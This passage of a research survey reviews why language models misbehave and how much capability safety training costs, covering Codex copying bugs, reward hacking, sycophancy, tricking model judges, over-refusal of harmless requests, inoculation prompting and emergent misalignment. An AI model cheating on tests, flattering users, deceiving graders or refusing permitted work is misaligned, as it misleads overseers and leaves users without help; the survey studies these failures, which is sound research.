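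These were small models trained on artificial text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Real documents contain clues to their reliability, such as their style or source. Researchers cannot easily rewrite an existing model's training data, but they can search it if the developer has published it.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, did this for computer code. They drew on a collection of 16,899 one-line bugs from open-source Java projects, each paired with its fix. They estimated whether the buggy and fixed versions each appeared in a public code collection that the tested models had trained on, then gave the models the code preceding the bug and had them continue it.

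The models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix. They did so even more often when the bug was in the training data, while the presence of the fix helped only slightly. Copying the more common version can't fully explain this apparent imitation, because for 67% of the pairs neither version was in the training data, and when only one was, it was more often the fix. The surrounding code may make the mistake more likely, since a programmer writing the same code had already made it.

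The result also depended on the measure. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the buggy and fixed versions by their least likely token, the models favored the fix whether or not either version had been in the training data. The researchers also did not control the training data, so the bugs in it may differ from the others in other ways, such as coming from more widely copied projects.

### Changing the prompt

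If a model gives the right answer when prompted differently, it was capable of giving that answer all along. Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this idea to test Codex, a set of GPT models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. They gave the models 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The examples were either correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that ran one step too far.

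Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after good ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with good ones, so it ordinarily wrote worse code than it could.

Log loss rewards this behavior if bad code tends to occur near other bad code. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports similar clustering in news articles. Annotators had labeled 2.1% of events as certainly false, but if one event in an article had this label, the chance that another did too was about 4.3%. A model that keeps track of whether a text has been reliable so far can therefore predict the rest better. This evidence is indirect, because the label can also mark an event that the article correctly says did not happen.

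Mark Chen and colleagues turned the test into a definition of misalignment. A model is misaligned if it gives an output the user doesn't want, even though it can tell which output the user wants and is capable of producing it. A model counts as capable of something if a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning can bring it out. Under this definition, the Codex models' extra bugs are misalignment, but a wrong answer to a multiplication problem from a model that cannot multiply is not.

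The scale test alone could have missed the problem. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, larger Codex models wrote more correct programs even after buggy examples, so someone who looked only at those scores would have seen an ordinary mistake fading with size. Only a comparison of prompts with and without buggy examples showed that the gap in correctness between them grew as the models got larger.

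A poor result after a strange prompt may mean the prompt confused the model. Mark Chen and colleagues considered this unlikely because they had chosen a common kind of bug and Codex had trained on plenty of poor code. But a prompt can improve a score without bringing out any knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a prompt encouraging GPT-3 to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%. Most of the gain came from noncommittal answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

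A new prompt can also reduce ordinary mistakes. For example, telling a model to spell out a word before counting its letters gives it a better method. The examples in the Codex test mainly changed the model's evidence about what kind of code would come next, so the improvement suggests imitation.

### Combining the tests

The three kinds of failure should respond differently to these changes:

| Change | Ordinary mistake | Failure caused by limited data | Failure at the population optimum |
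|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same data | Becomes rarer | Invented facts remain and copying increases | Approaches the rate in the data |
| More data of the same kind | Becomes rarer | Becomes rarer | Remains |
| Stronger optimization, judged on new data | Becomes rarer | Remains where the data give no answer | Remains or grows |
| The wrong pattern becomes more common in the data | Changes little | Depends on whether the data also supply the missing fact | Becomes more common |
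| A prompt that calls for accuracy | Helps if it leads to a better method | Can bring out "I don't know" but not the missing fact | Can bring out the right answer if the model has learned it |

One test is often not enough. A birthday the model invented persists as the model grows, just as a myth would, and a developer can distinguish the two only by adding data or checking whether the answer was in the training data. These predictions also assume that everything else stays the same. A larger commercial model usually comes with new data and new post-training, so comparing it with its predecessor tests several changes at once.

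The simplest test for sycophancy is to ask the question again without the user's suggestion. If the model gives the same wrong answer, it probably learned that answer in training. If it answers correctly, the suggestion changed the answer, and the developer can use the other tests to find out whether training rewarded agreeing with the user.

### Does each objective have its own kind of failure?

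All these tests require experiments. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, suggests that the character of a failure may already indicate where it came from:

| What training rewards | Expected misbehavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | The Bing chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife in 2023 |
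| Human approval | Flattery and sycophancy | GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Ruthlessly satisfying the letter of the check | Recent incidents in which models hacked other systems to cheat on a task |
| Approval from another language model | Tricking the judge, especially on tasks it cannot follow | Models that make poor work look successful |

Byrnes reasons that a model behaving at random would just be useless, so any recognizable pattern of misbehavior must come from some stage of training. He offers the scheme as a rule of thumb, based on other people's reports.

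One reader of the post objected that imitation may explain why a chatbot could be spiteful, but not why Bing's was so much worse than other models of the time. Another argued that the last three rows describe the same problem, a model optimizing for a grader's approval. A third thought the row for human approval combined several faults, because a single rating mixes warmth, honesty, safety and tone. Byrnes accepts that people and language models share some weaknesses as judges, but expects that the best ways to win over people will differ from the best ways to win over models.

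Sycophancy also fits the scheme poorly, because Yang and colleagues traced much of it to stages other than preference training. Fine-tuning examples written by other models may have passed it on. Byrnes agrees that this kind of transfer can happen, and that a model trained to imitate a ruthless optimizer may become one even though its own objective is ordinary log loss. The kind of failure therefore depends on the source of the data as well as the objective.

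The two are also hard to tell apart because developers train each model on several objectives and rarely publish the details. Byrnes expects the resulting failures to be mixed, with a model inferring from context which kind of grader it faces and behaving accordingly. Byrnes's post responds to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes (a tirade)* (2026), in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes many of the faults seen in everyday use to habits. These habits presumably earned rewards during training, and they persist even when a user makes clear that they are unwelcome. The writer accepts that models can also adapt to a grader's apparent preferences.

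A commenter on that post noted that developers commonly have language models grade work against criteria that other models wrote. If so, the same stage of training may combine automatic checks with a model's approval, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one caused a failure.

If nostalgebraist is right about habits, they would also make the prompt test less reliable, because a habit that training rewarded might persist under every prompt and look like a lack of ability. A developer would then have to compare the model before and after each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did with open models.

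Even correctly matching a failure to an objective would not show whether the model or its grader had made a mistake. If a judge approves bad code because it cannot follow the code, it has made a mistake that a more capable judge might avoid. But a better reward model would not remove flattery that raters actually prefer.

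## How much of the capability loss is unavoidable?

A developer who has traced a failure to the objective can train the model against that failure, but the model may then get worse at something else. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because the unwanted output and the wanted ability need the same information. A model that doesn't know which enzyme nerve agents block is less useful to a poisoner, but it also can't explain to a medical student how the antidote works. Other losses come from the training method, which changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. A different method might have left those weights alone.

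One method that avoids a capability loss is enough to prove the loss avoidable, but proving it unavoidable takes an argument that covers every possible method, like the theorems on validity and breadth. The failure of every method tried so far isn't proof, because an untried method may still work.

*Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety discussion site GreaterWrong, defines the tax to include extra developer time and computation as well as lost capability. A method that preserves abilities by using more computation therefore still carries an alignment tax.

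### Early measurements of the alignment tax

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, preference training lowered scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI then mixed in updates that lowered the log loss on pretraining text. This improved scores on all four tests, and raters liked the answers as much as before. The model now scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three.

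A stronger KL penalty worked less well, since it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. One likely reason is that the penalty limits changes in the model's outputs only on the prompts used for preference training, whereas pretraining text exercises many other abilities.

Ouyang and colleagues worried that the alignment tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models. But a lower benchmark score is a drawback only if people want the model to do the task being tested. Such benchmarks mostly test classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customers' use of the models. On customers' prompts, raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

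Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed the tax through training. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on its own highest-reward answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. They compared many remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. The best was usually the simplest, which averages the weights from before and after preference training:

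θ_average = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Raising the averaging coefficient α from 0 to 1 moves the model from its old behavior to its new one. Averaging beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as preference data. That was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it probably missed many of the abilities it was meant to protect.

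Averaging only the early layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. The fully trained model had therefore lost more ability than was necessary to reach its reward. Choosing a separate α for each third of the network gave a similar result on Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. But Lin, Lin and colleagues did not eliminate the loss or determine how small it could be.

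### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and safety training can badly damage this ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They used two versions of the data, one with a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and one from the SafeChain dataset with long reasoning.

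| Stage of training | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals left the model less capable than it had been before reasoning training. The examples probably taught it to cut its reasoning short on every question, including math problems, which isn't necessary for refusing harmful requests.

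Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their own results suggests otherwise. After safety training on SafeChain, the model LIMO fell from 49.5% to 41.4% on the science test GPQA, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO became no safer, so its lower score can't be a result of becoming safer.

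A third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a closely related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, which therefore resembled the model's own writing. But the share of its answers that were harmful also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The familiar data may have done less damage to the model's abilities, or it may just have changed the model less overall.

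### Removing the part of an update that does damage

If the damage comes from changing shared weights, a developer can try to leave those weights out of the update. Suppose a model has only two weights, and its math ability depends only on the first. If the update from safety training is (1, 1), projection removes the part that would affect math and leaves (0, 1), which still makes the model safer, though by less than the full update would. If the update is (1, 0) instead, all of it would affect math, so projection leaves (0, 0). No small change can then make this model safer without affecting its math, so the loss is unavoidable.

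In a real model, the gradient of the loss on some ability gives the direction to protect. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *g* is the safety gradient, the projected gradient is

g − (g · u) u

A small step along the result leaves the loss on that ability unchanged, to a first approximation.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, applied this to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They estimated one direction from examples of helpful answers and one from examples of truthful answers, using about 200 examples for each, and recalculated both as training went on. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples:

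| Training | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Broad exam (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Adversarial wording (AdvGLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.5 | 0.79 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| Averaged weights | 66.7 | 2.24 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| General data mixed in | 70.4 | 3.47 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
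| Projection | 87.4 | 3.61 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 69.7 |

Projection kept most of the safety gain and undid most of the damage to factual answers and instruction following. It barely helped on AdvGLUE, perhaps because neither protected direction covered the abilities that test measures. The choice of directions mattered in a separate test with DPO, where protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.17%.

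The capability loss was harder to remove when training was more intense. After fine-tuning followed by DPO, Llama 3.1 8B's instruction-following score fell from 67.3% to 43.3%. Projection brought it back to 57.7%, which is still 9.6 points below where it started.

### Safety training with rewards for reasoning

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined projection with reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, the model earns rewards for recognizing the harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and offering useful safe advice. It trains on math, code and general questions at the same time. The method removes any part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the gradient for those questions, and leaves the safety gradient unchanged when the two agree. In the two-weight example, it would keep the whole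 update (1, 1) if increasing the first weight improved the model's math.

The paper calls all these rewards verifiable, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for rewards from a simple deterministic function. The math and code rewards fit that definition, but the safety rewards come from GPT-4o's grading and can reflect its mistakes.

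The average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.0 to 92.8. Its average on five tests of math, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, although its score on one coding test fell by 6 points. The averages of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models rose slightly. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU.

Projection explains only part of this result. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on a math test and from 33.7% to 32.5% on the coding test. Training on reasoning questions alongside the safety data mattered about as much.

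Sun, Liu and colleagues also measured how often models refused harmless requests, some of which superficially resembled harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1, an earlier fine-tuning method | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3 | 96.1 |

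SAVeR² caused almost no loss on the reasoning benchmarks, but the trained model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests chosen to be tricky, about five times as many as before. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower because most requests are less tricky, but a needless refusal leaves the user with no help from the model. Adding harmless examples to the training data more than halved these refusals and lowered the safety score by only 3 points.

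### Measuring the damage fairly

A method can seem to lose little capability because it changes the model less. In the table for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged weights preserved more ability than plain fine-tuning, but the model also resisted far fewer harmful requests. A fair comparison requires a curve for each method showing how much ability remains at every level of safety. If one method's curve lies above the other's throughout, that method is better at any level, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much safety the developer wants. Lin, Lin and colleagues drew such curves by varying the strength of each remedy. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), which measures how training a model on one value disturbs its others, compares fine-tuning and DPO at six points during training.

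Popular benchmarks can miss losses of rare knowledge. Plain fine-tuning lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only 1.5 points but eliminated three-quarters of its correct answers on SimpleQA. Merullo and colleagues' weight edits likewise did the most harm to recall of less common facts. Testing Qwen's accuracy when it has to answer every question would show whether it lost those facts or only stopped giving them as answers.

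A single average can be just as misleading. Sun, Zhang and colleagues average the percentage change from the original model across ten tests and get 33.9% for plain fine-tuning and 39.1% for projection. About 30 of the 33.9 points come from one safety test, on which the score rose from 16.0 to 64.2. Without SimpleQA, where a difference of less than 3 percentage points counts as a large relative change, plain fine-tuning would have the higher average. The researchers advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

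Training budgets also need to match. On the same safety data, plain fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection therefore reduced the capability loss but used more computation than plain fine-tuning. SAVeR² also trained its models on math and coding during safety training, so comparing them with the original model could hide a capability loss that this extra training offset. A better comparison would be a model with the same math and coding training but no safety training.

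Small differences in benchmark scores may be noise. The AIME math contest used by Huang and colleagues has 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% after training on SafeChain amounts to three problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 common benchmarks, meaning that the top models had nearly the same scores. Such benchmarks may not detect a modest loss of capability.

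### Is part of the tax structural?

Results so far suggest that most of the capability loss comes from flaws in current methods. Mixing in pretraining text, averaging weights and projection each recovered abilities that simpler training had damaged, and some changes improved ability along with safety or reward. But some loss remained in several of these experiments, and reducing it doesn't prove that it can be eliminated.

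*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of the capability loss that might remain. It assumes that a model represents safety and each ability as directions in its internal activity. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the unit-length safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the ability directions. In the two-weight example, the safety direction (1, 1) scales to about (0.71, 0.71), so τ is 0.5. For a change of fixed size, the largest safety gain that leaves the abilities untouched is √(1 − τ) of the largest gain possible, which is about 71% in this example and zero when τ is 1.

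Some overlap arises because a model must fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected tax rate is

τ = τ₀ + m′/d

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *m′* the number of abilities that have no real connection with safety. With 400 such abilities, the second term is 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.025 in one with 16,000. It doesn't shrink if the number of abilities grows as fast as the model. The first term, τ₀, comes from overlap in the tasks themselves and stays the same at any size. Young expects it to be near zero for arithmetic and translation but positive for persuasive writing, which needs the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does, and for advanced chemistry.

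Young proposes testing this by measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes, but reports no such experiment. The tax would be incidental if it kept falling as models grew, and structural if it levelled off. Results from Sun, Zhang and colleagues for three sizes of Qwen2.5 allow a rough check. Plain safety fine-tuning reduced instruction-following scores by 24% at 0.5 billion parameters, 6% at 3 billion and 11% at 7 billion. SimpleQA scores fell by 87%, 75% and 76%. Neither loss shrinks steadily with model size, but the safety gains also differed between sizes, and three models are too few to reveal a plateau.

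Another weakness of the theory is that τ is the same whether a safety update would harm an ability or improve it, because squaring the projection discards its sign. Young shows elsewhere in the paper that improving an ability can also improve safety. A high τ therefore indicates only that safety and the ability are linked, and a developer still has to find out whether they conflict.

The calculation, like projection, also applies only to small changes. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts safety updates to those that leave the model's processing of general-purpose text unchanged. Young reports that this method lost less than 1% on most benchmarks, but more on some in math and coding. Those larger losses could be structural, or the approximation could have been inaccurate.

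Two analyses of the reverse problem, in which later training erodes a model's safety, explain how protecting a fixed set of directions can fail. *The Geometry of Forgetting* approximates the damage from a change δ in the weights as ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the model's safe behavior is to each direction, so doubling the change quadruples the damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, the weight changes turn toward the sensitive directions as training proceeds. If the same happens to abilities during safety training, directions that were harmless at the start may not stay harmless. Consistent with this, Sun, Zhang and colleagues got a SimpleQA score of 1.50% when they never recalculated the protected directions during DPO, no better than without projection, and 3.35% when they recalculated them every five steps.

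The clearest structural loss comes from missing information, not geometry. Suppose 100 people send a model the same chemistry question in the same words, and 95 are students while five intend harm. If the model sees only the question, no training method can make it answer the students and refuse the others. It can only choose how often to answer, and each refusal is 19 times as likely to fall on a student as on someone who intends harm. Missing information mostly doesn't explain the needless refusals in the SAVeR² tests. People had judged those requests harmless from the text alone, so the model had the information it needed.

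## Which changes to training or use leave capability intact?

If 95 students and five poisoners send a model the same words, no training method can teach it to tell them apart, but extra information could. Similarly, a model trained on a mix of myths and corrections has to give some probability to each. If its input shows which kind of text comes next, it can predict both well, and a developer can then ask for only one kind.

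Most of the remedies so far either change the reward, like threshold scoring and the smallest penalty on agreement, or limit the side effects of an update, like gradient projection. A developer can instead change which distribution the model estimates, or the conditions under which people use the estimate.

### Labeling good and bad text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied conditional training to pretraining. A classifier scores each sentence, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of it based on the score. The model trains on all the text with the usual log loss. When people use the model, the system supplies the "good" label and the model continues from there.

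In the earlier example, 70% of the texts on a question state a myth. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of those texts bad and 90% of the true texts good.

| Texts | Myth | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 30% |
| Labeled good (34% of the total) | 21% | 79% |
| Labeled bad (66% of the total) | 95% | 5% |

A model that learns the last two rows is a correct estimator, because averaging them by their share of the texts gives the first row. The labels also make the texts easier to predict, reducing the average log loss on them from 0.61 to 0.29 nats, whereas capping the myth at 10% raised it to 1.64. Korbak and colleagues' models also had to predict the labels, which adds some loss. The 21% of myths that remain under the good label come from the classifier's mistakes, so a better language model would still reproduce them.

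Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. Conditional training cut the output's average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The classifier that produced these scores had also labeled the training data, so this test would miss any toxic language that the classifier doesn't recognize. The models also resisted hostile prompts better than ordinary models did, but their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of an automated search for such prompts.

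The conditional models lost little capability on language tasks. They slightly outperformed ordinary models at predicting the last word of a passage, and came closest to matching them on a set of language-understanding tests. They did worse at writing working programs, and their output was less varied.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested a related method at 1.7 billion parameters. They scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages, so that the model learned to predict the tag near such text. As the model writes an answer, the system looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations that are most likely to lead to the tag. They also rewrote harmful text as educational material and added examples of refusals. To see whether the training lasted, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded after further fine-tuning on harmless math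 problems:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| With harmful text rewritten as education | 33.6 |
| With refusals as well | 25.1 |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0 |
| With the warning tag as well | about 8 |

Scores on standard benchmarks were comparable to those of a model trained on ordinary web text. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

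When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. That model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, so the timing of the tag may not explain the whole difference. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing while keeping the data sources fixed. Models were often most robust in ordinary use when the safety interventions started after 20–60% of pretraining. But when the system also steered the model away from unsafe text as it wrote, starting at the beginning worked best.

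Labels can't supply missing facts. A model that has never seen someone's birthday will still have to guess if it is prompted for the true date, though labeled text could teach it that reliable writers sometimes say they don't know.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during fine-tuning that openly asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This requires only a description of what is wrong with the data, rather than the label for every passage that conditional training requires.

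For example, suppose a developer has useful programming examples, but many of the solutions cheat by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. If the model cheats 5% of the time, its loss on the choice to cheat is 3.0 nats, and training pushes it strongly toward cheating. If an instruction to cheat raises that probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1 nats. The gradient on the log-odds of cheating, which is 1 minus the probability of cheating, falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The model then has little left to learn about cheating but can still learn other things from the examples.

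*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed this selectivity with math answers written in all-caps Spanish. After training on these answers with an instruction to speak Spanish, GPT-4.1 answered new questions almost entirely in English but still often in capitals. The instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitalization less well, but it didn't have this effect on a smaller Qwen model.

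In another paper of the same name, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four problems:

| Unwanted behavior in the data | Effect of inoculation | Effect on the wanted ability |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Less cheating | More correct programs than after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Rating restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance | Less reliance on the false cue | Recovered most of the lost accuracy with the best instruction |
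| Telling users that their math is right | Less sycophancy with most instructions that called the user correct | Slightly lower accuracy on the trained task |
| Insults in persuasive replies | Less harassment with four of five instructions | Slightly more persuasive |

Fine-tuning improved the programming model under two of the four instructions to cheat, even though every solution it trained on was a cheat. It presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the same examples.

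Small changes in wording mattered. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that strongly produce the unwanted behavior in the model before it is trained. In four of five tests, the strength of this effect correlated with the benefit at 0.57–0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet training with them still reduced cheating, which the explanation about small gradients doesn't account for.

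Inoculation prompting also reduces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues told the model during training that it was a malicious assistant. This nearly eliminated the effect on standard tests, and the model still learned the narrow habit. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction during reinforcement learning for production models at Anthropic.

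### Where the unwanted behavior comes back

Inoculation makes the unwanted behavior conditional on a request, so anyone who asks for it can still get it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with such requests. More seriously, harmless prompts can also bring the behavior back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when questions followed the training format. They trained ten more copies with an inoculation instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten copies gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the original instruction, the rate was close to 100%. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!",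 the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across copies. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates.

With a different inoculation prompt, leakage occurred only when the test prompt was very similar to it. Leakage also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to answer in a format resembling code, a model trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

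Good estimation may explain some of this leakage. If every training example comes with the same instruction, the data don't show which part of the instruction matters. A model that responds to any mention of roleplaying fits the data as well as one that responds only to the exact request. Conditional training reduces this ambiguity because the model sees both labels.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, restored the contrast by leaving the request for the unwanted behavior out of some training examples. They assumed that the developer could identify a few clean examples, 5% of the data, that showed the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them to make up 25% of training. All other examples kept the request. Across six pairs of traits, this method produced less leakage than standard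 inoculation and preserved more of the wanted behavior. Models trained this way also had higher average scores on two tests of math and knowledge than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no clear difference in instruction following.

Leakage rose substantially when bad examples got into the clean set, but treating clean examples as bad had little effect. A developer should therefore accept only examples that are almost certainly clean, even if few remain. However, Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced these mistakes at random, and a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest bad examples.

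Training the model on its own outputs can also help. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong trivia answers on request, then trained it on those answers with the same request. Similar and opposite prompts no longer caused misaligned answers, and the original request caused them about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Qwen3-32B did not show the same benefit. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced but did not eliminate leakage.

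Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They train the adapter to produce the unwanted behavior, freeze it while the model learns from the mixed data, and then remove it. This resembles adding a sycophantic direction during fine-tuning, and it works even for behavior that no prompt can produce. In one test, models learned French from text in a cipher without reliably learning to write the cipher, whereas ordinary inoculation failed to stop them from learning to write it. The simplest adapter caused far fewer accidental triggers than a prompt but preserved less of the wanted behavior. Versions that preserved more of it generally suppressed the unwanted behavior less and caused more accidental triggers.

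Another approach is to teach the model a special token for unsafe behavior late in pretraining, then include that token in the instructions during fine-tuning on risky advice. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that related phrases such as "quarantine mode" still increased misalignment after this fine-tuning, even in prompts without the token. The same prompts had no such effect before the fine-tuning.

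### Removing a topic from the training data

Filtering the training data changes the distribution that the model estimates. If the remaining data don't explain how to make a virus more infectious, a model that can't explain this can still estimate them just as well.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning biology related to weapons. Their filter sends documents with at least two blocklisted terms to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove them. Because most documents never reach the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

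The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. This durability matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can modify.

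Filtering the training data hurts people who need the removed material for good purposes. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed every document with two blocklisted terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the final stage of training, the blocklist flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier judged nearly half of those acceptable, so the blocklist alone would discard a lot of ordinary science. Even with a perfect classifier, some knowledge would be both dangerous and useful. For example, the test of dangerous knowledge includes questions on viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy. Tests of unrelated abilities can't measure how much less useful the model becomes to gene therapists.

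More precise filters reduce the accidental loss of other abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this by removing medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, but did less damage to other abilities. Filtering was more effective in larger models, and for the largest, matching an unfiltered model's medical ability would take about 7,000 times as much computation. With enough pretraining, the method also worked despite errors in the labels. Developers could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions.

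Filtering works less well against behavior that doesn't depend on specialized facts. Maini and colleagues' model became easier to misuse when it was trained only on the safest text, probably because it had never learned to recognize harmful requests. Removing text can also reduce general ability. Of the methods Korbak and colleagues tested, filtering left the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much larger model, on two of three tasks. A filter that removed every page mentioning a myth would also remove the pages that correct it.

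### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model predicting how an AI assistant would behave may draw on them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) therefore generated millions of documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well, often after considering a harmful option. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

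Each test scenario offered two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI. The share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9% on scenarios like those in the generated documents, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios the documents didn't cover. Filtering out existing discussion of AI lowered the 45% only to 31%, and adding stories about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

The effect persisted after fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

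Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, but some individual scores fell much more:

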